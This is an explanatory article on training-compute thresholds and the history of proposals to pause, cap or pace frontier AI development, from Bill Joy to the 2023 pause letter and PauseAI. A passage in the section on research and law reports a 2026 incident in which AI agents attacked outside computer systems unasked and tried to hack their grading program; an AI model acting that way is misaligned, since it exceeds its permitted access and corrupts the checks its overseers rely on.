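# Compute thresholds and the history of proposals to pause or slow frontier AI development

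## What training compute is, and what a pause or a cap would stop

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed ways to stop or slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The proposals range from a halt of a few months to an international ban that could last decades. Many rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule might require companies to tell the government about training runs above a certain size, or it might forbid such runs. The effect of either rule would depend on how developers make these models and how closely the size of a training run corresponds to what the finished model can do.

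### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text to produce output text. The parameters start out random. In the main training run, which developers call pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each one from those before it. A program scores the predictions with a number called the loss, which is higher when the predictions are worse. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The whole process repeats for weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

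The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a usable one by training it further on examples of good answers, human ratings of its own answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Inference doesn't change the parameters, but it also uses compute. Newer "reasoning" models use much more compute for inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

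For most of the past decade, capability gains came largely from bigger main training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. A limit that counts only the main run therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

### Why more compute has meant more capability

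With more compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters, train it on more text, or both. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell smoothly, following a power law. When compute was divided optimally between model size and text, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 3%, and multiplying it by ten reduces the loss by about 11%, which helps explain why developers have multiplied their training compute instead of increasing it slightly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

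The curve is an observation and may not hold everywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local fit whose slope varies by setting, and adds a floor below which the loss does not fall.

A lower loss is only worth paying for if the model also gets better at things people want done. It usually does, and developers can sometimes predict by how much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes how Meta did this using a set of small models, each trained with at most 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros). The team fitted one curve relating compute to the loss on the correct answers of a science quiz, ARC Challenge. It fitted a second curve, using older models as well, relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly. For a model trained with 3,800 times as much compute, the team predicted a score only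 slightly below the one the model later got. This is about as favourable a case as one could pick, with a single quiz and models from one company, but it shows why companies are willing to commit a large budget before they have seen the result.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. It is a total, while the speed of a chip or data centre is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, has a top speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler calculate that it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

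Regulatory proposals use both units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster of chips and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster that sustained 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

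training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Producing the guess takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

GPT-3, the model that OpenAI described in 2020, makes a convenient example because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published both inputs. It has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion, to be exact) and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

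6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention usually made up less than 10% of the total compute for the models they examined. Developers still use this method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, also omits attention, which makes its count about 2% too low. For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times the figure for GPT-3.

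Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and for these the formula should count only the active ones. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That makes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4 × 10^25, thirty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above a 10^25 threshold.

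### From operations to chips and days

A number like 10^25 FLOP is easier to understand in terms of hardware. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for arithmetic common in training. No large run reaches that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The Llama Team measured 380 to 430 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, so 400 × 10^12 is a reasonable round estimate of a chip's useful speed.

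One H100 therefore does about 3.5 × 10^19 useful FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which is 2,900 chips for 100 days or 29,000 chips for ten. The same arithmetic gives the following figures for training runs of other sizes.

| Training compute | H100 chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 290 | 3 |
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 9,100 | 91 |
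| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (largest Llama 3) | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 29,000 |

These figures depend on how efficiently the run uses its chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) records 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100 on a much smaller cluster of 128 chips, which would bring 10^25 FLOP down to about 207,000 chip-days. A newer chip helps less than its rating suggests. The B300 in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has more than twice the H100's top speed, but the Beam developers got 21% of that speed in steady running and 18% on average once they included warm-up after restarts. That average is almost exactly the speed Meta got from an H100. Conversions from a threshold to a number of chips, or from a number of chips to a training run, are therefore likely to be off by about a third in either direction.

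The cost is uncertain in the same way. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs $7 million if H100s rent for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At Meta's measured speed and the same rental price, the run would cost about $12.5 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and everything after the main run.

### Triggers and ceilings

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can work out a run's FLOP from its plans before training starts, when there is no model to test. Large runs also need thousands of scarce, expensive chips, which few organisations have, so regulators can watch those few and leave universities and small firms alone.

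A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If the threshold is a trigger, the developer must do something, such as notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities, and may then carry on. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a trigger. If the threshold is a ceiling, also called a compute cap, any training run above it is forbidden.

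Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny of some models, but they are wary of using them for more than that. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect, so compute is a very crude guide to danger. They would base a developer's obligations on the results of the closer scrutiny. They also hold that, other things equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, so that it applies to fewer models.

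By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose low compute limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24. GPT-3 would have needed approval, and the largest Llama 3 model used 38 times the limit. They chose such low numbers because nobody knows what size of run becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high could lead to human extinction.

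Heim and Koessler, like Scher and colleagues, accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler are designing ordinary regulation, where needless restriction does real harm, so they take this crudeness as a reason to regulate lightly, while Scher and colleagues take it as a reason to leave a wide safety margin. Which approach is right depends much more on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is than on any technical fact about compute.

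### Pause, ban, cap and pacing

People often use these words for the same proposal, but they differ in what they forbid and for how long.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined activity, here usually the training of models more capable than existing ones. It ends on a set date or when some condition is met. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary worldwide halt to training above a compute threshold.

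A permanent ban has no planned end, but a pause that lifts only when a demanding condition is met can be very close to a ban in practice. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that is formally a pause, since it would end once developers can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think this could take decades.

A cap limits the size of training runs. Developers may keep training new models below it indefinitely, and the cap itself may be temporary or permanent. It can be used to carry out a pause, as in the Pause Button, or serve as a standing limit in its own right.

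Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, without necessarily stopping development. The word became common in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, with further limits to follow. The proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), would base the limits on how well a model predicts text and on other measurements, rather than on FLOP. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

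A cap on training compute alone would let companies keep running their existing models and use as much compute for inference as they like. Whether they could also keep improving those models through post-training depends on what the rule counts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised excluding post-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run and developers repeat it so often that measuring every round would be a nuisance. That was reasonable for a trigger at the time, but it is a weak basis for a cap now that so much of the improvement happens after the main run.

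Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another gap. It cannot by itself advance the frontier, since the stronger model must already exist, but it cheaply spreads abilities to developers who could not have paid for the original training run.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the main complication for any compute threshold, because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold still gets a worse model than current methods would otherwise allow, and that methods improve gradually for everyone, so this progress is not a form of cheating. That is somewhat reassuring if the threshold is a trigger and the worry is evasion, but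 much less so if it is a ceiling, because developers will be able to train stronger models below it even if nobody is trying to evade the rule.

One answer is to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly using broad tests of capability, and lower it when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise the threshold as well as to lower it. A fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as chips get cheaper, and some models above it may turn out to be harmless.

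Scher and colleagues would lower the compute limit if necessary, but their treaty also restricts research into AI algorithms where the work leads towards superintelligence. This restriction is far more intrusive to police than a limit on compute. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers are working on.

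## From early calls for restraint to the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, confronted the difficulty of policing research in an April 2000 essay for Wired, well before today's AI existed. He worried that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might each produce something able to copy itself out of control. People could escape the danger by spreading into space, but that would leave most of humanity behind. They could also build defensive "shields", but he thought these would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

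His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States unilaterally stopped developing and which an international treaty banned in 1972. Joy acknowledged that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear work in 1945 split fairly cleanly into military and commercial, and a bomb test leaves radioactivity that other countries can measure. Companies would pursue the new technologies for profit and in many places at once, so inspectors would need access to computer networks and trade secrets, and would depend on scientists brave enough to report their colleagues. Limits on compute later appealed to campaigners partly because inspectors can find and count chips, which avoids some of these problems.

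### Texts that asked for research, cooperation or a way out of a race

The best-known texts of the next two decades asked for much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is an open letter by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want, but does not call for a halt. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement dated 11 January by a research centre in Cambridge, says that the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang also signed. So many developers probably signed because they did not have to give anything up.

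Two years later, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Only a few touch on the pace of development. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The principles don't specify what those measures would be or who would impose them.

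In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, provided the rival shared its values and took safety seriously. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared a race in the last stages of development that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

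Under this promise, OpenAI would have left the race, but its rival would have continued at full speed with OpenAI's help. OpenAI would also have judged whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The same charter committed the company to staying at the cutting edge, so an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken its promise. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 contain no such clause, as Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026). Instead, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a pause than the old clause was, but it has no trigger. The charter was still on OpenAI's website two months after the new principles were published.

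### Why people worried about AI had not tried to slow it

In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote that the people who feared AI most had spent about fifteen years on the enormously ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious to discuss.

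Grace collected the reasons people gave her for not trying to slow AI down. They said that if the United States slowed down, less careful countries and companies would develop advanced AI first, and that coordinating the whole world was too hard. They said that safety researchers had friends at the AI companies, needed their goodwill, and would be betraying them. Some argued that a delay would only postpone disaster by a few years, or that safety research might be nearly useless until just before dangerous systems exist, so an early delay would be wasted. Grace also suspected motives that people were less keen to defend, such as not wanting to die shortly before AI makes very long lives possible.

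Grace's main reply was that restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, although the countries concerned never explicitly agreed to avoid it. These cases show that people can hold up a valuable technology for decades. The vaccine case also shows that too much caution can do harm, and Grace granted that much of this caution was probably excessive. As for betrayal, she pointed out that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either. She also listed milder ways to slow AI, such as reducing the compute available for it, for instance by regulating the production and trade of chips.

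Grace answered the arms-race argument with a set of simple games. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon or, in this case, a powerful AI. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten units that the other owns. She then changed the game so that building by either player destroys everything both have, with a probability of 100% or 50%. One player's expected payoffs are as follows.

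| This player | The other player | Ordinary arms race | Certain ruin if anyone builds | 50% chance of ruin if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each side does best by copying the other. By the same calculation, building is always the better choice when the chance of ruin is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. Between those figures, it is better only if the other side builds too.

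Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. Using a larger loss lowers the first turning point but leaves the second at 90%, because once the other side builds, a player faces the risk of ruin whether or not they build too. So even a player who is very frightened of AI has a reason to build if the other side is sure to, and to stop if they can trust the other side to stop. In this model, the value of a pause depends almost entirely on whether it covers everyone who could build.

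### What the March 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several non-profit groups. It calls on "all AI labs" to immediately pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

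Very few laboratories could have trained such a system. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a week later, acknowledged this and described those affected as "a very small pool of actors". The pause would have bound OpenAI first, because a company still behind GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If that was right, a six-month pause would have disrupted OpenAI's work very little and had little effect overall.

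The institute wanted companies to step back from the race to build ever larger systems whose abilities nobody could predict, and to work on making current ones more accurate, transparent and secure. It did not ask anyone to switch off existing models or to stop AI research in general.

#### No measure of "more powerful"

The letter does not define "more powerful". A model can be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at translation, and a developer doesn't know how capable a model will be until after training. In its answers, the institute changed the wording to "larger than GPT-4", which means something different, and raised the objection that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, and that a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it did not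 suggest a number.

Setting a compute threshold at GPT-4's level would have been awkward because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used for the model. The institute's policy paper of April 2023 relies on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who put it at about 7,000% more than GPT-3, or roughly 70 times as much. Given 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which some 6,400 H100 chips could perform in 100 days at the speed Meta later measured. A government could have written that figure into a rule, but only OpenAI would have known whether it matched GPT-4's actual compute. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have exceeded it.

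#### Length and verification

The institute described the length of the pause in three ways within a month. It asked for "at least 6 months" in the letter, six months in its answers to questions, and, in the policy paper, a pause for companies "until they have protocols in place" that would make their systems safe. A pause with an end date is a modest request, but one that lasts until developers can demonstrate safety might never end. Some signatories may have had the first kind in mind and others the second.

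The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The games in Grace's essay suggest that the rest of the proposal depends on this condition, but the letter gives no method for meeting it. The institute's policy paper did propose some tools, such as monitoring data centres and building software into chips to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Governments had yet to set up any of these, and the pause was partly meant to give them time to do so, even though they would have needed such tools to check the pause itself.

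#### What the time was for, and what governments should do

Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The institute cited the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent in a footnote, but those require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Many ordinary products meet that requirement, but nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model met the institute's stricter standard, and it's hard to see how six months would have changed that.

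Meanwhile, the letter said, policymakers should work on new regulators, tracking of powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm, ways to tell real content from synthetic, and public funding for safety research. If companies could not agree on a pause quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter did not specify which governments should act, under what law, or with what penalties.

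#### OpenAI's own words

The institute supported its demand by quoting OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI had published shortly before the letter, said that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. The institute added, "We agree. That point is now."

This was fair in one respect, since OpenAI also wrote that a slower transition would be easier to make safe and that developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. But OpenAI had discussed limiting the growth of training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year. Such a limit might have meant doubling compute each year, while the institute wanted no increase beyond GPT-4. OpenAI also held that society would adapt best if developers released gradually stronger systems and learned from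 how people used them, a process that a halt would interrupt.

### Signatures and the companion paper

The Future of Life Institute's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026, most of them added early. The institute counted over 20,000 in April 2023, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the number above 30,000 that September. Signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names, and pranksters added people who had never signed, including LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta. By the end of March, the institute said it had verified the prominent names at the top. It also accepted that not every signatory agreed with every line.

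Three weeks after the letter came the companion paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It has seven recommendations for governments:

- require independent auditing and certification of certain AI systems before release
- regulate access to large amounts of computing power
- set up national AI agencies
- make developers liable for harm
- prevent and trace leaks of models
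- spend more on technical safety research
- set standards for identifying AI-generated content

The Future of Life Institute based its recommendation on computing power on the usual argument that compute roughly tracks capability and is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Developers would have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of compute, and chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were. The assessment requirement is a trigger in the sense used earlier, because a developer that passed could go ahead. The institute wanted it to be permanent, and proposed the six-month pause as a temporary ceiling to allow time to set it up.

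Some of the other recommendations were more demanding than their titles suggest. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Any new national AI laboratories would devote at least a quarter of their resources to safety. The paper contrasts nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, although the second figure is probably too low, according to a footnote.

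### The dispute over the letter

#### Would the time have been any use?

Many critics doubted that anyone could do much in six months, and the institute partly agreed. It wrote in the companion paper that governments might not carry out all its recommendations in that time, but that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started. In its answers to questions, it said more bluntly that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the proposal could at least help to gather political will. That may well be true, but it justifies calling for a pause more than carrying one out.

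The Brookings commentary *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that as the end date approached, some people would want to extend the moratorium, some to lift it and some to replace it with different rules, and that companies would be unable to plan hiring or research in the meantime. A pause that ended when developers met a stated condition would have been easier to plan around, provided somebody could tell when they had met it.

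Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a different objection about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for AI companies to slow down but wrote that a pause in 2023 had "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying how to align them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" for this work and thought an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

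Grace had heard this argument among others in 2022, that safety research is worth most just before dangerous systems arrive. It is convincing for laboratory work on alignment but much less so for the rest of the letter's programme. A government can set up a regulator or pass a liability law without having a deceptive model to study, and a law passed in 2023 would have been in force by the time Amodei wanted companies to slow down. He also had a stake, since Anthropic was one of the laboratories the letter addressed.

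Waiting for dangerous models also risks waiting too long. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, made this point in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) on the letter's first anniversary, by which time the companies had sped up instead of pausing. He complained that even the more careful companies meant to experiment until the danger was clear and only then think about stopping, which he compared to braking with the front wheels already over a cliff. Whether that is fair depends on how much warning the models give, which neither side could have known in 2023.

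#### Present harms

The first work cited in the letter's first footnote is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of large language models. The four were unhappy to be cited. They replied publicly that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to an imagined future and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including labels for synthetic media, but thought that hype about AI overshadowed them.

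The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of concern are compatible, and pointed to its earlier support for the EU's AI Act and other rules aimed at present harms. The letter does begin its list of dangers with propaganda and lost jobs, and the auditing and liability measures it proposed would have helped people harmed by existing systems. The pause itself would not have helped them, because the institute wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" cause discrimination and misinformation, and a halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left existing ones running. The critics were therefore right about the pause but had a weaker case against the rest of the letter.

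#### Research, law and enforcement

Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team, and LeCun opposed any halt to research. In a joint online discussion in April 2023, they argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research and development alone. In their view, a pause would delay the benefits of AI to prevent harms that were still speculative.

In support of restricting research, the institute could point to another meeting at Asilomar, in 1975. Biologists had stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which they join genes from different organisms, because they feared a laboratory accident. At the meeting they agreed on safety rules and prohibited some experiments, and they then resumed the others. The pause did the field no lasting damage, but it was an easier case because the researchers were few and no large industry yet depended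 on their work.

The distinction between research and products holds only if a model can do no harm before its release. That assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023 but no longer is. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

Brookings also worried about lost benefits, in education and legal services for example, but focused on whether an American moratorium could work. No federal or state agency had clear authority to order one, so the American government would have had to give itself that power before it could step in quickly, as the letter proposed if the companies did not pause. A company might also have argued that the constitutional right to free speech covers training a model on lawfully obtained data, a claim no court had tested. A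 pause organised by the companies themselves also carried legal risk, because rivals who agree to stop competing may break competition law. Amodei conceded in 2026 that some forms of coordination between AI companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Brookings argued that nobody would detect a violation without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium, are "readily accessible" and have countless innocent uses. The institute's policy paper says, however, that the most advanced models require thousands of specialised chips for months and that the supply of those chips is highly centralised. The institute has the better argument for training runs larger than GPT-4's, since it would be difficult to buy or rent thousands of such chips without the seller or the data centre's operator noticing. But Brookings was right that the government in 2023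 had neither the staff nor the reporting rules to make use of this, and would have had to rely on companies to certify their own compliance. It was also right to ask who would define the size limit, and how, since the institute had not specified either.

Brookings added that an American moratorium would have no force abroad. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it had also said that the work would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to be useful would therefore be safe from foreign competition only if it included the foreign competitors.

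Both sides also appealed to nuclear power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander relayed the argument that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. The example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under which, on this account, there have been no major accidents and hardly any new plants since 1975. Aguirre drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which followed from poor training and weak safety standards, effectively shut the industry down, and that a similar disaster would do the same to AI. The two accounts disagree on whether there was a major accident, so we can conclude very little about AI from the example.

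#### Too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also declined to sign, because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote in Time on 29 March 2023 that he respected those who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than none. But he expected that anyone who built a sufficiently intelligent AI with current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that learning to build one safely might take decades. On that view, a pause that ended before the problem was solved would only delay those deaths. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved.

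## Open letters and campaigns since May 2023

Yudkowsky had wanted far more than a six-month pause, but the next widely signed text did not ask for a pause. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a priority worldwide, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Later campaigners again asked for a stop, but disagreed about what should stop and when it could restart. In 2026 employees of the AI companies asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

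### One sentence about extinction

In a short preface to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety says it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge", so that people who took the danger seriously would know how many others did too. The statement included no request for any company to stop anything or any government to pass a law.

The May statement asked for so little that it attracted signers the March letter could not. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, although the companies they led, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were among the few able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the statement and the letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, according to the Center for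 AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed each signature by email or in person, which prevented the fake signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute two months earlier.

Timnit Gebru, a critic of the March letter, objected that some of the people warning about extinction had put billions of dollars into the companies building the technology. This is fair criticism of the executives, who made no commitments and continued their work, but it doesn't apply to most of the professors who signed.

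In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the March letter had damaged the May one. He said opponents used the March letter for years to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must want an immediate pause, which he said was usually untrue. He had at first been glad that the March letter existed, but later called that reaction a mistake.

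### PauseAI and the street campaigns

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job as a chief executive on hold. The group first protested that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries before a government summit on AI in Seoul.

Like the March letter, PauseAI called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it dropped the six-month period. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, the pause would last until people know how to build such systems safely and "keep them under democratic control" (PauseAI, 2024). PauseAI adds that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train them. The proposal would still allow narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images.

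PauseAI proposed that all members of the United Nations sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve training runs above a certain size and new models before their release. PauseAI also defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which the March letter did not define. A model would qualify if it had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

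The compute limit is a little odd, because the outside estimate that the Future of Life Institute used puts GPT-4 itself at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the limit. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, had also exceeded it by the time PauseAI published this version, although the model had well under half the permitted number of parameters. The capability test would cover a model that beat GPT-4 with less compute, so it would have applied to smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved. But someone would have to judge a model's capabilities before it was trained, and PauseAI doesn't say who or how.

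PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example of the model size at which a developer would need the agency's approval. Training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three or four days. An agency that used this threshold would therefore spend much of its time reviewing university projects.

PauseAI also worried that if training a superintelligence one day cost only a few thousand dollars, nobody could enforce a limit by tracking chips. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and perhaps limiting progress in chips. These would be severe restrictions on research, but the need for them follows fairly directly from algorithmic progress if the pause is to last for decades.

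PauseAI argued that individual countries should act at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies were. But it accepted that no country or company would hold back for long if its rivals did not. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. In the invitation, PauseAI asked every chief executive to support a pause "in principle", meaning they would back one if every other player paused too and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were keeping to a treaty.

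In Grace's games, a player who fears a 50% chance of ruin does best to hold back as long as the other side does. An executive with that fear would lose nothing by promising to hold back if rival companies did the same. The promise would not slow AI development by itself, but each one would make it harder for other companies to say that their rivals would never agree.

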